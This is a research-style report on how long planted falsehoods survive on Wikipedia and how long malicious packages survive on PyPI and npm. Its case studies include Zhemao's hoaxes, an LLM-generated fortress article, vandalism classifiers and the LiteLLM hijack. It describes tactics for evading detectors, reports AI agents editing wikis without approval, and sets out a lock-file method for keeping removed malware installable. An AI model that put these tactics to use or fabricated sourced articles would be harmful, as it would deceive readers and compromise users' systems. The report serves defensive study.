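| Author registered within the previous hour | about 3% | 25% | 60% | 25% |

A page with a high share of plain text has few links, references, images or information boxes. By this measure, successful hoaxes looked much more like ordinary Wikipedia articles than failed ones did. Editors sometimes suspected real articles of being hoaxes when they lacked these features.

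Some hoaxers also seem to have planted mentions of their subject in other articles before creating the hoax. Other articles mentioned the subjects of 40 percent of successful hoaxes before the hoaxes existed, compared with 20 percent for failed ones. For 24 percent of successful hoaxes, the first mention appeared less than an hour before the hoax, compared with under 5 percent for genuine articles. Anonymous users inserted 45 percent of the first mentions of hoaxes, compared with 19 percent for genuine articles. The researchers suspected that many of these users were the hoaxers but couldn't confirm it.

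To see whether ordinary readers could spot a hoax, the researchers paired 64 successful hoaxes with genuine articles of similar appearance. Each of the 320 pairs went to ten paid raters, who had to pick the hoax without searching the web. They were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, and the hoaxes they found hardest to identify were about 2.7 times as long as the easiest. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018) notes that trained patrollers make similar mistakes, approving long hoaxes with many references.

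A classifier (a program trained to sort articles into hoaxes and genuine ones) scored 86 percent on the same pairs. Besides the page itself, it used the author's editing history, earlier mentions of the subject and how closely the linked articles were connected to one another. With only the features visible on the page, its accuracy fell to 47 percent, no better than chance, so its advantage over people came from information the raters didn't have. A passage retrieved from an index like Xiong and Zhang's doesn't include the author's history either.

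The classifier was 92 percent accurate on a separate test with equal numbers of hoaxes and genuine articles. It would be much less useful on the whole of Wikipedia, where hoaxes are rare. If one article in 1,000 were a hoax and the classifier erred 8 percent of the time on both kinds, then among 100,000 articles it would flag 92 of the 100 hoaxes and 7,992 genuine articles. Only about 1 percent of the flagged articles would be hoaxes.

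Even so, the classifier found hoaxes that people had missed. When Kumar and colleagues ran it over Wikipedia's full history, it flagged an article on Steve Moertel, supposedly a Cairo-born popcorn entrepreneur in the United States. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted the article, which had been online for 6 years and 11 months. Any study of exposed hoaxes done before then would have left it out.

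### Zhemao and Amberlisihar

Adding to a hoax can make its older parts harder to doubt. Between 2012 and 2022, a Chinese Wikipedia editor using the name Zhemao wrote more than 200 interconnected articles containing invented medieval Russian history, after some earlier embellishments on Chinese subjects. The articles described a silver mine at Kashin, a real town that never had one, and relations between princes of Tver and dukes of Moscow. One article, on three invented Tatar uprisings, was nearly as long as a novel and included a map.

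Zhemao claimed to have a doctorate from Moscow State University and used at least four other accounts to support her work. Many of her citations named real books, but in some cases the edition or page didn't exist. For example, she cited a Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia that nobody had published. Editors usually checked that an article had proper sources and wasn't obviously plagiarized, but they didn't check whether obscure Russian books supported the text.

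Her article on the Soviet deportations of Chinese people contained fabrications, yet editors had approved it as a "featured article", a mark of high quality. Others had translated it into English, Arabic and Russian, which put copies in sources with different editors.

The hoax went undiscovered for ten years, until a Chinese novelist, Yifan, came across the silver mine article while researching a book. He saw that the Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects were much shorter or missing, and that a citation about medieval mining led to an article on modern automated mining. He asked Russian speakers to check other references and published his findings in June 2022. Editors deleted most of the articles that month, but a month later volunteers were still reviewing her edits to more than 300 articles.

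The article on Amberlisihar described a fictional Ottoman fortress, supposedly built in 1466 by Mehmed the Conqueror at Trabzon in Turkey, and covered its construction, wartime damage and present condition. According to Hindustan Times, a language model generated the article and its detailed citations, a contributor added it in January 2024, and it went undetected for ten months. TechSpot reports that it was 2,000 words long and included enough real facts to be believable. A group of editors who look for machine-written text identified it, and it has since been deleted.

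The ten months may be slightly wrong, because Slashdot's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* discussed the group's work in October 2024, only nine months after the reported start. The exact length matters less than the change in effort. Zhemao spent years inventing detail and sources, whereas a language model can produce a long article with plausible references in minutes. If editors still take as long to check such an article, anyone can now create hoaxes much faster than editors can check them.

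### Citations of retracted papers

Unreliable material can last just as long when nobody means to deceive. Journals retract papers made unreliable by error, misconduct or another serious problem, and the retraction dates are public. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026) used these dates to measure how long English Wikipedia articles kept citing retracted papers without a visible warning.

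The researchers found 1,181 citations of 833 retracted papers on 900 pages. For 28 percent of the citations, the page mentioned the retraction from the start. Editors had added 608 citations before the paper was retracted and another 237 afterwards without a warning. The researchers set aside 83 of these that editors had corrected before the official retraction date, and timed the other 762 from the retraction or the citation's first appearance, whichever came later.

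By 24 October 2024, editors had corrected 484 of these citations, and 278 (36 percent) remained uncorrected. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or 3.7 years. Unlike the figures from revert logs, this estimate accounts for the citations that were still uncorrected. The longest-lasting of those had stood for 16.7 years.

| Field of the retracted paper | Citations timed | Median time to correction |
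|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 100 | 228 days |
| Social sciences | 60 | 724 days |
| Health sciences | 324 | 1,846 days |
| Life sciences | 278 | 2,720 days |

Another figure is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the curve. They report many quick corrections followed by a long tail, but also that 67.3 percent of citations remained uncorrected after 1,000 days. If so, editors corrected about a third of the citations in the first 1,000 days and another sixth in the next 344 days, which would mean corrections sped up. The median of several years is probably right, but the shape of the curve is less certain.

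The times are also longer because Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if it was removed or a warning was added in the main text. They didn't count the notices that a program called RetractionBot had put in the reference list for 59 percent of the citations they timed. A reader who checks the references would see such a notice, but an assistant that retrieves only a passage from the body of the article might miss it.

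Citing a retracted paper doesn't necessarily make a sentence false, so these times don't strictly measure how long falsehoods survive. The comparison with planted content is still useful because editors here had the unusual advantage that someone else had already found the problem and published it in a searchable record. With an invented fact, an editor has to become suspicious first. Papers with more academic citations also tended to take longer to correct, possibly because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

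### Common features and frequency

Most of the long-lived cases had text that read like the rest of Wikipedia, and many had references that looked genuine. Low readership helped some of them survive, but it wasn't essential. Tynan's invented fact survived nearly 200 edits to the page, and Zhemao's featured article had passed a review. These cases lacked a reader who both doubted the claim and could check it. A popular article is more likely to have such a reader, but even many visitors add little protection if they take the references on trust.

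Obscurity can also be a disadvantage for an assistant. A false statement about a famous philosopher competes with many accurate pages, but when a user asks about an invented fortress, the hoax may be the only detailed page the retriever can find.

Famous cases can't show how common long-lived hoaxes are. Journalists write about Zhemao because ten years is unusually long. Trends in lists of exposed hoaxes are also hard to interpret. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) uses a public list of hoaxes that editors discovered outside patrol, and finds that most date from 2005 to 2007 and that the number declines from 2008. The start of patrol and a fall in editing activity may explain some of the decline, but newer hoaxes have also had less time to be discovered.

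Kumar and colleagues' systematic collection gives a rough minimum for the number of long-lived hoaxes on Wikipedia at any one time. If 1 percent of the 15,593 hoaxes with a known patrol result lasted more than a year, about 156 hoaxes lasted a combined total of at least 156 years. Spread over the roughly eight years between the start of patrol and the study, that averages about 20 at a time. A Wikipedia snapshot from that period therefore probably contained, among millions of articles, at least 20 hoaxes that had lasted or would last more than a year. The true number must be higher, because this estimate leaves out undiscovered hoaxes and all the time after each hoax's first year.

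The closest thing to a measured frequency of false facts in genuine articles comes from random sampling. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes research that used a language model to help look for contradictions and estimated that at least 3.3 percent of facts on the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. Honest mistakes and outdated figures also cause contradictions, so the planted share is unknown and may be tiny. The estimate also leaves out planted facts that contradict nothing else on Wikipedia. One of the researchers' examples came from a dataset published in 2021, and editors still hadn't corrected it when The Signpost wrote about it four years later.

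## What shortens the lag on Wikipedia

Every edit to Wikipedia passes through several defences. Software can block it before it appears, a bot can revert it seconds later, and a model can mark it as suspicious for patrollers, the volunteers who check edits. On some language editions, an established editor also has to approve a newcomer's edit before ordinary readers see it. Automatic reverting and advance approval clearly reduce how long readers can see bad edits. There is much less evidence that any of these defences speeds up the removal of the slow tail, the minority of bad edits that last for weeks or years.

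Wikimedia staff writing on Wikimedia Phabricator sort Wikipedia's defences by speed. Filters act before publication, bots often act within seconds, and patrollers watching new edits act within seconds or minutes. A bad edit that gets past all three is usually found within days but occasionally takes years, and finding it depends on an editor happening to read the article or looking into the same person's other edits.

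### Filters and page protection

The first defence is the edit filter, a rule that software applies when someone tries to save an edit. A filter may check for a banned link, a banned title or a pattern from earlier vandalism. Depending on the filter's setting, the software refuses the edit, warns the editor, or accepts the edit and tags or logs it. According to *Wichtige Fragen*, a set of research notes on these filters, editors can report mistaken refusals, and filter managers should set filters to refuse edits only rarely and after thorough discussion.

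An edit that a filter blocks is never published, so no crawl or snapshot can copy it. Filters work against vandalism that recurs in a recognisable form, but a new sentence falsely saying that a bridge has closed to lorries would not match any rule.

Administrators can also protect a page so that only established accounts can edit it. They mostly do this after a page has attracted trouble, so protection does little for an obscure article that nobody has attacked. The English Wikipedia also stops new editors from creating articles directly. Halfaker and Geiger (2019) say in *ORES* that this restriction is ostensibly meant to reduce patrollers' workload, but it also makes hoax articles harder to create.

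### Bots that revert edits

On the English Wikipedia, a bot called ClueBot NG scores new edits with a neural network, a program that has learned from examples to recognise vandalism. The bot automatically reverts any edit that scores above a threshold, which its operators set by choosing what share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism when that share is 0.1 percent, and about 55 percent when it is 0.25 percent.

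Suppose that 4,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. At the stricter setting, the bot removes 1,600 of them and 96 good edits, or about one good edit for every 17 bad ones. At the looser setting, it removes 2,200 bad edits and 240 good ones. The looser setting therefore removes 600 more bad edits but also 144 more good ones, or about one for every four. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a discussion on Wikipedia, one of the bot's developers defended the looser setting and argued that most of the good edits it reverted were poor in some way.

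In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) measured the bot's effect by studying four periods in the first half of 2011 when it was not running, each lasting from days to weeks. These outages are a natural experiment because they were presumably unrelated to the vandalism arriving at the time. While the bot was down, the overall time to revert almost doubled. Editors at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made in those periods, but they eventually reverted those they had missed.

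ClueBot NG seems mainly to have caught vandalism that people would have caught later. Catching it sooner still helps, since fewer readers see it and fewer crawlers copy it. But the study gives no reason to think that the bot finds many edits that people would have missed. The outages happened fifteen years ago, and today's patrollers have better tools, so an outage now might have a smaller effect.

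Automatic reverting can put off new editors. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker et al., 2013) identifies the software used to reject contributions as a key cause of the fall in the share of newcomers who stay. On the Spanish Wikipedia, a volunteer's bot, PatruBOT, reverted so many good edits that confused editors complained to the team whose scores it used. Other editors checked its reverts together, agreed that it made too many mistakes, and had an administrator block it. SeroBOT replaced it in 2018 and used a higher threshold for reverting edits.

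The Wikimedia Foundation's own tool, Automoderator, has since replaced SeroBOT. Automoderator reverts an edit if a model predicts that other editors would very likely revert it. Each community chooses its own threshold, which can be anywhere from 0.85 to 1 with the multilingual version of the model. The foundation recommends starting high, for example at 0.99, and lowering the threshold while checking for mistakes.

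The Wikimedia Foundation's *Quantitative analysis comparing anti-vandalism bots and Automoderator* shows why communities need to check how Automoderator performs on their own wiki. It estimates what the tool would have done on the Simple English Wikipedia from 25 to 31 January 2026 at a threshold of 0.87, which staff had estimated from Indonesian data to give an error rate of about 1 percent. Automoderator would have reverted about 582 of 4,508 edits, including 87.5 percent of those that the existing bot reverted. People and bots together reverted only 509 edits in the sample, so at least 73 of Automoderator's reverts, or one in eight, would have removed edits that everyone else left in place.

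Some of those 73 may have been vandalism that nobody had noticed, which someone could check by reading the edits. The staff member who commented on the result thought editors were unlikely to be missing many bad edits, and concluded that the Indonesian threshold probably did not suit this wiki.

The usual measure of a bot's mistakes probably undercounts them. It counts a revert as mistaken only if someone other than the original author later undoes it, but if a bot reverts a newcomer's good edit and the newcomer gives up, nobody may ever restore it. By this measure, the error rate was 6.2 percent for the existing bot on Simple English Wikipedia and 1.7 percent for the one on Romanian Wikipedia, although a volunteer familiar with the Romanian bot wrote that its real numbers were much higher.

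The Foundation planned to compare median revert times before and after communities adopted Automoderator, and it also lists views of vandalized pages as a key metric. It does not appear to have published results for either. Because of the plan's 12-hour limit, even a clear improvement in the median would not show whether the slowest reverts had become faster.

### Scores that tell patrollers where to look

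People have to check the edits that bots leave alone, and there are far too many to read. Halfaker and Geiger calculate that checking the 290,000 edits made each day across all language editions would take 483 hours, even at ten edits a minute. A reasonably good model can set aside the 90 percent of edits that look least suspicious, which cuts the work to about 48 hours and still leaves almost all of the most blatant vandalism for people to check.

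Halfaker led the development of ORES, a Wikimedia service that provides such scores. A patrolling tool sends ORES an edit's ID number, and ORES returns the probability that the edit is damaging, usually in about a second. The model bases this estimate on features such as swear words, the size of the change, and information about the page and the editor. A separate model estimates whether the editor meant well, so patrollers can treat a beginner's mistake differently from vandalism. For some of these models, volunteers label thousands of sample edits without seeing who made them.

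The features can mislead in ways that only speakers of the language notice. Early on, the Italian model treated "ha" as a sign of vandalism because vandals often type it as laughter in English, but in Italian it is an ordinary form of the verb "to have". Italian patrollers found the pattern by collecting the model's mistakes and sorting them by theme, and the developers corrected the error.

Newer revert-risk models estimate the probability that someone will revert an edit. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one trained on edits in 47 languages from the first half of 2022. Four language models first score the page title and the text that an editor added, removed or changed. A classifier then combines these scores with counts of what changed, the difference in length, the language and information about the editor.

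The researchers tested the model on edits from the following week. Given one reverted edit and one unreverted edit, it ranked the reverted one as riskier 88 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for ORES. When they set each system to catch 75 percent of the reverted edits, 28 percent of the edits the new model flagged had been reverted, compared with 22 percent for ORES. This would usefully reduce patrollers' work, but they would still read more than two acceptable edits for each bad one.

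### Choosing a threshold

Counts in the Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* show what a threshold does in practice. Staff scored about 3.4 million edits to the German Wikipedia, made from August 2024 onwards, and chose the threshold at which the model would flag 15 percent of the edits that nobody had reverted. That threshold was 0.56. Scaled down to 10,000 edits, the results were:

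| | Score above 0.56 | Score below 0.56 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reverted the edit | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Nobody reverted the edit | 1,440 | 8,160 | 9,600 |
| Total | 1,760 | 8,240 | 10,000 |

A patroller who reads only the flagged edits reads 18 percent of all edits and sees 80 percent of the ones that editors reverted. Editors left about four in five of the flagged edits in place. This is acceptable for a reading list, because a patroller can glance at a good edit and move on. A bot that reverted every edit flagged at the same threshold would undo 1,440 edits that editors had left in place, along with 320 that they had reverted.

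Raising the threshold would flag fewer good edits but miss more bad ones. Lowering it would catch more bad edits, but patrollers would have to read many more edits to find the last ones. At a threshold of 0.32, ORES caught 75 percent of damaging edits on the English Wikipedia, and patrollers had to read 11 percent of all edits. The Wikimedia Foundation's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* reports that at a threshold of 0.148, possibly with another version of the model, ORES caught 91 percent, but patrollers had to read 26 percent of all edits.

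The same rule also works much better in some languages than in others. In each row below, the model flags 15 percent of the edits that nobody reverted.

| Wikipedia | Threshold | Reverted edits that the model flags |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | 0.35 | 97% |
| German | 0.56 | 80% |
| Japanese | 0.78 | 56% |
| Malay | 0.94 | 30% |

Communities revert edits for different reasons, so these percentages don't reflect vandalism detection alone. Still, patrollers on the Malay Wikipedia who relied on this list would miss most of the edits that somebody later reverted.

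### Which newcomers the models flag

Information about the editor makes the scores more accurate but also counts against newcomers. In the test data used by Trokhymovych and colleagues, editors reverted edits from people without accounts about 8 times as often as edits from registered users. ORES flagged them disproportionately, 20 times as often as registered users' edits, while the best version of the new model flagged them 9.5 times as often.

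When the researchers left out the information about editors, this ratio fell to about 3. The model also became less accurate overall. At the setting that catches 75 percent of reverted edits, the share of flagged edits that somebody had reverted fell from 28 to 20 percent. A community that wants to treat unfamiliar editors more equally therefore has to have patrollers review more edits or accept that they will miss more vandalism.

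An early version of ORES was much more biased against editors without accounts. When the developers had the model score a set of test edits as though people without accounts had made them, it classified nearly all of them as damaging. Another type of model trained for the same task could still tell good edits from bad ones, and the developers changed their method.

### Patrollers and watchlists

Patrollers use the scores to filter the list of recent changes or to sort edits in tools such as Huggle, which shows new edits one after another. People using these tools can respond within five seconds. Other editors keep watchlists of articles and check each change to them. A watcher who knows the subject may recognise a false date that a patroller would miss, but only if the article has an active watcher.

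It is less certain how much the scores themselves shorten revert times. The Wikimedia Foundation (2016) planned to compare revert times on Wikidata before and after ORES became available there, expecting more people to patrol. The first analysis of Wikidata's revert times used a 48-hour cutoff, so it could not have detected a change in the slowest reverts.

### Approval before publication

The flagged revisions system holds back edits by people the community does not yet trust. Each edit waits in a queue until an established editor accepts, changes or reverts it, and ordinary readers see the last approved version in the meantime. Edits by trusted users appear at once. On the German Wikipedia, an account becomes trusted automatically after at least 300 edits and 30 comments explaining them.

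Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 language editions for the twelve months before and the twelve months after each one introduced prepublication moderation. They counted the edits that readers could see before someone reverted them. The monthly number of these edits dropped sharply as soon as moderation began, by 1.8 standard deviations for people without accounts and by 1.3 for all editors together (a standard deviation measures how much the number usually varied from its average).

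The system did little to drive newcomers away. Before the change, about 67 percent of registered newcomers whose first edits were not published returned to edit again, and the system lowered this figure by roughly 2 percent. People without accounts probably contributed somewhat less. The researchers found no clear change in the quality of submitted edits, so the system hides bad edits without discouraging people from making them. Their data could have missed moderate effects because the 17 communities differed so much.

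Waiting times differed most. In this study, the median delay for people without accounts was two hours on the German Wikipedia and more than 13 days on the Russian one, which had about an eighth as many reviewers. Volunteers told one another that German reviewers reviewed nearly every edit within a day. The German median for June 2024, given earlier, was even shorter, though some edits waited for days.

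A long queue also delays corrections. If a reader without an account fixes a false date on the Russian Wikipedia, other readers may still see the error for two weeks. The system therefore reduces how long bad edits from strangers stay visible, but it can prolong errors already in the approved version.

Reviewers mainly look for vandalism and obvious mistakes. If a reviewer approves a plausible falsehood and nobody reverts it, Tran and colleagues' measure does not count it as a bad edit. Trusted users also bypass the queue, and someone as patient as Zhemao could easily make 300 acceptable edits first.

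Requiring approval before readers see an edit can also keep bad edits out of a retrieval index, since a crawler that requests a page as an ordinary reader should receive the approved version. A snapshot is protected in the same way only if its makers choose approved versions over the latest ones.

Despite these results, few language editions use the system. Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, called for every edition to adopt it, but users raised more concerns as it spread (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024). In April 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped new installations because of technical problems and the staff time they required. By then, 24 Wikipedias had it. The English Wikipedia uses a similar system, called pending changes, on a much smaller scale.

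### Machine-written text

All of these defences depend on someone having time to check, and machine-written text gives editors more to check. In March 2026, the English Wikipedia adopted a rule against using language models to generate article text. The rule should make removal easier, because an editor who recognises machine-written text can object to it without proving that any sentence is false. Similarly, editors removed several of Magnus's invented claims because they lacked a source or were trivial, not because anyone had shown they were false.

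Machine-written text is hard to recognise, though. *WETBench* tested detectors of such text on Wikipedia, covering three kinds of writing task in three languages. Detectors trained for the purpose were right 78 percent of the time on average, compared with 58 percent for those without that training, which is not much better than chance.

The same weakness affects estimates of how many new articles are machine-written. Suppose the true share is 5 percent and a detector is right 78 percent of the time on both kinds of article. Among 1,000 new articles, it would flag 39 of the 50 machine-written ones and 209 of the others. Counting the flagged articles would therefore give an estimate of about 25 percent, about five times the true share. An estimate is useful only if the researchers have measured how often their detector flags text that people wrote, for example by running it on articles from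 before large language models existed.

The volunteers of the AI Cleanup project, who exposed the Amberlisihar hoax, look for machine-written articles themselves. They can look up a citation and find that the book does not exist, which a score cannot do. This work is slow. A model can write fluent sentences with references in the expected format, without the clumsiness that used to give many bad edits away.

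AI agents can also edit without a person choosing each change. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2026 that AI agents had edited its wikis without approval, almost entirely in test areas that general readers do not see.

### Would better classifiers shorten the slow tail?

A more accurate model would probably shorten the lag somewhat. Obvious vandalism sometimes lasts for months because nobody is watching the page, and such a model would catch some of it on the first day. Patrollers who spend less time on good edits could read more of those with middling scores. A model can also search old edits, as Kumar and colleagues' classifier did when it found a hoax that had been online for almost seven years.

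The way revert-risk models are trained limits what they can do about plausible falsehoods. Trokhymovych and colleagues' training data labels an edit as bad if somebody reverted it. A false sentence that nobody had found by then is labeled acceptable, so the cases in the slow tail teach the model that such sentences are fine. The test uses the same labels, so if the model correctly flags a falsehood that every editor missed, the test counts that as a mistake. A higher score shows that a model is better at predicting what editors notice, which may have little to do with its ability to catch the falsehoods they miss.

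Another limitation is that the model receives the changed text and who changed it, but no source against which to check the claim. If someone changes the year of a battle from 1466 to 1467, the edit looks much the same whether it corrects an error or introduces one. Formisano and colleagues' study of politicians' pages fits this explanation, since it found that problematic edits with low predicted risk could remain for long periods. The revert-risk model also excludes edits that create new pages, so it would not have scored the first version of a hoax article.

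People who plant falsehoods can also adapt. They can use an old account, which lowers the score, and match the article's style. ORES even let users score the text of an edit without saving it. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which presents a model for detecting vandalism on Wikidata, acknowledges that publishing the code and data could help people design edits that escape detection. The developers published them anyway so that the community could check and improve the system, and they leave the final decision on each edit to a person.

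In the earlier example of 100 bad edits, a new classifier could reduce total survival time more by finding edits that editors miss than by speeding up the repairs they already make. After a year, the 92 edits that editors repaired had stayed up for a combined 460 days, and the eight they never found for 2,920. If a better classifier halved the survival time of the 92, the total would fall by 230 days, or 7 percent. If it instead found four of the other eight within a day, the total would fall by 1,456 days, or 43 percent.

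The improvements measured so far are mostly of the first kind. The second kind would probably require a tool that compares the claims in an edit with other evidence, as the search for contradictory facts described by The Signpost did. An editor would still have to decide which of two conflicting statements was true.

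## How long malicious packages and code stay available

Package registries are almost as open as Wikipedia, but far fewer people read what others upload. npm, the main registry for JavaScript, holds more than 3.57 million packages and does little to vet new ones, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026). Programmers usually install a package by name and run it without reading the code. Anyone who notices malicious code has to report it and wait for the registry's administrators to remove it.

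How long malicious code survives depends heavily on how it got in. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that most malware on PyPI, the main registry for Python, arrives as a new package, sometimes under a name that people might type by mistake for a popular one. New malicious packages can go unnoticed for years, probably in part because few people install them. In a hijack, an attacker publishes a malicious version of a package that many people already use. Hijacked releases usually last only hours, but people and automated systems can download them more than 100,000 times before they disappear.

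### New malicious packages

The longest average comes from an early study, *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm et al., 2020), which found that malicious packages had been available for a mean of 209 days and a maximum of 1,216 days (more than three years). As with vandalism on Wikipedia, a typical package may have been available for much less time than the mean. The figures also cover only packages that somebody had found.

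In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan and colleagues (2021) ran an automated analysis of more than a million packages on PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, and checked the suspicious ones. They identified 339 previously unknown malicious packages, including 291 on RubyGems, and the registries removed 278 of them after the researchers reported them. Three had gone undetected despite having more than 100,000 downloads each.

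Removal records can miss whole campaigns. *A Time Series Analysis of Malware Uploads to Programming Language Ecosystems* (Ruohonen and Saddiqa, 2025) counted the malware entries in a public database of open-source security problems in April 2025. The database had 20,481 entries for npm and 8,966 for PyPI, but only 8 for Go modules (packages). *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) later found 2,289 malicious versions of Go modules from a single campaign that began in March 2025. Some of those appeared after the April count, but the count for Go was probably also low because few people had been looking.

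Registries publish much shorter times for handling reports. PyPI's *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) shows that administrators completed most responses within about eight hours and almost all within a few days. In 2025, PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports. Administrators handled 66 percent of them within 4 hours and 92 percent within 24 hours, and the slowest took 4 days (PyPI, 2025). PyPI does this with one full-time safety employee, helped by volunteers and outside researchers, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

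These times start when somebody reports a package, so they leave out how long it went undetected. If a package sat unnoticed for three years and administrators removed it two hours after the first report, it would count as two hours. The difference between Ohm and colleagues' 209 days and PyPI's few hours therefore can't be used to measure progress.

*CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and had been on PyPI since March 2021 when somebody discovered it in November 2024. That lag of three years and eight months is longer than Ohm and colleagues' maximum, and the package had 37,100 downloads by then. Most new malicious packages probably reach far fewer people. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that 219 newly discovered ones, which PyPI confirmed and removed, had 39,420 downloads in three months. That is an average of 180 each, and automated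 copying may account for some of the downloads.

### Hijacked releases

Popular packages have many users who may notice a problem, and security firms watch these packages closely. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 hijackings between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish malicious releases. The 41 releases, across 15 packages, stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days.

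The sample favours attacks that were discovered and well documented. Santos-Grueiro included an incident only if an advisory or a published investigation named the malicious versions, and took only one or two packages from campaigns that affected many packages.

Some earlier cases lasted longer. JFrog's *N-Day Hijack* (2023) compares five cases from 2021 and 2022, including two in which developers sabotaged their own packages in protest. People noticed two within a few hours, and the others after two, five and eight days. The eight-day case was node-ipc, whose developer added code that overwrote files on computers in Russia and Belarus. Users elsewhere saw no damage, which may explain the delay.

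### LiteLLM, March and October 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library for sending requests to many companies' language models through one interface. Programmers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. In March 2026 it was compromised in a chain of attacks. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the chain to 19 March, when attackers published a malicious release of Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without requiring a specific version. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that attackers used the compromised scanner to get the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

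The malware in litellm 1.82.8 was discovered because a mistake made it keep starting new copies of itself until a researcher's computer crashed, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The researcher's employer, FutureSearch, posted updates through the day in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event | Source |
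|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Dholakia and Jaff |
| 10:52 | They upload 1.82.8, which runs the malware whenever Python starts | Integrity360 |
| 11:48 | FutureSearch discovers the malware | Integrity360 |
| About 11:58 | PyPI receives the first report | PyPI, counting from 10:39 |
| 12:30 | FutureSearch warns that 1.82.7 is malicious too | FutureSearch |
| 13:03 | FutureSearch notes that the maintainer's account has closed the public discussion and that hundreds of bots are flooding it | FutureSearch |
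| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM | PyPI, counting from 10:39 |
| By 16:00 | LiteLLM's team and PyPI delete the malicious versions | Dholakia and Jaff |

Accounts disagree about when the quarantine began. PyPI gives a total exposure of 2 hours 32 minutes, which puts the quarantine at 13:24 if PyPI counted from the second upload. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it at about 13:38. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but this figure is almost certainly wrong because it would put the quarantine at about 11:19, half an hour before FutureSearch's discovery.

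The malicious LiteLLM versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in that period, or about 780 times a minute. At that rate, they would have passed the Amazon credential stealer's 37,100 downloads in about 48 minutes. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the same period. PyPI therefore estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installs fetched the newest version. The rest presumably specified an older version and so avoided the malicious ones.

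Three days later, attackers from the same campaign hijacked Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes a second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026. This time several security firms spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for another hour and a half.

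| Attack | Upload to first report or detection | Total time on PyPI | Share of that time after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 1 h 19 min | 2 h 32 min | 48% |
| Telnyx, March | 1 h 45 min | 3 h 42 min | 53% |
| LiteLLM, October | Up to 6 min | About 1 h 43 min | At least 94% |

The March figures measure the time until PyPI received its first report, and the October figure measures the time until anyone first detected the hijack, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, detection came more than an hour sooner in October than in March, while total survival fell by only 49 minutes. Once scanners find a hijack within minutes, any further reduction in survival has to come from acting on their alerts faster.

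The October release also stayed available longer in some places than in others. LiteLLM's developers also distribute it as Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Tags such as "latest" pointed to a malicious image until 13:51 on one image registry and until 14:20 on another, almost an hour after PyPI removed the package.

### What remains after removal

Taking down a malicious release stops new installations but does not remove it from computers that already have it, and the attackers keep whatever it stole. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were on PyPI for less than three hours in March 2026. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data from the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security.

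Removing a package from a registry may not even stop new installations. Many projects use a lock file, which records the exact version of every package so that each installation gives the same result. For CERT.at's *Lock the Ghost* (2026), Kamil Mankowski uploaded a package to PyPI's test site, made a project depend on it, and used uv, a Python installer, to write a lock file. After he removed the package, an ordinary installation failed because the registry no longer listed it, but installing from the lock file worked.

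The Python tool uv can still install a package after PyPI removes it. PyPI takes the package out of its index but keeps the files, and uv's lock file stores their direct addresses so that uv can skip the index. Mankowski tried four Python tools that support lock files, and only uv installed removed packages. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, the index holds about 36 terabytes of live package files, and another 36 terabytes from deleted releases and abandoned uploads are in cold storage.

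Mankowski's test used a harmless package that its owner had removed. He also found a real example in umap, another harmless package. Its owner had removed it about two months before 1 January 2026, but its last legitimate version was downloaded more than 1,000 times after that date, mostly through uv's lock-file command. For a few other removed packages he found only a handful of downloads, and he suspects the problem is small in practice.

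An attacker could deliberately remove a malicious package and still have people install it. Mankowski describes uploading the package, recording its address in a project's lock file and removing the package at once, before security firms scan it. Reviewers rarely read lock files closely because they are long and generated by software. PyPI recommends lock files as a defence, and they keep a project from picking up a newly hijacked release. But someone who created a uv lock file during the few hours when a malicious release was online could keep installing that release after it was removed.

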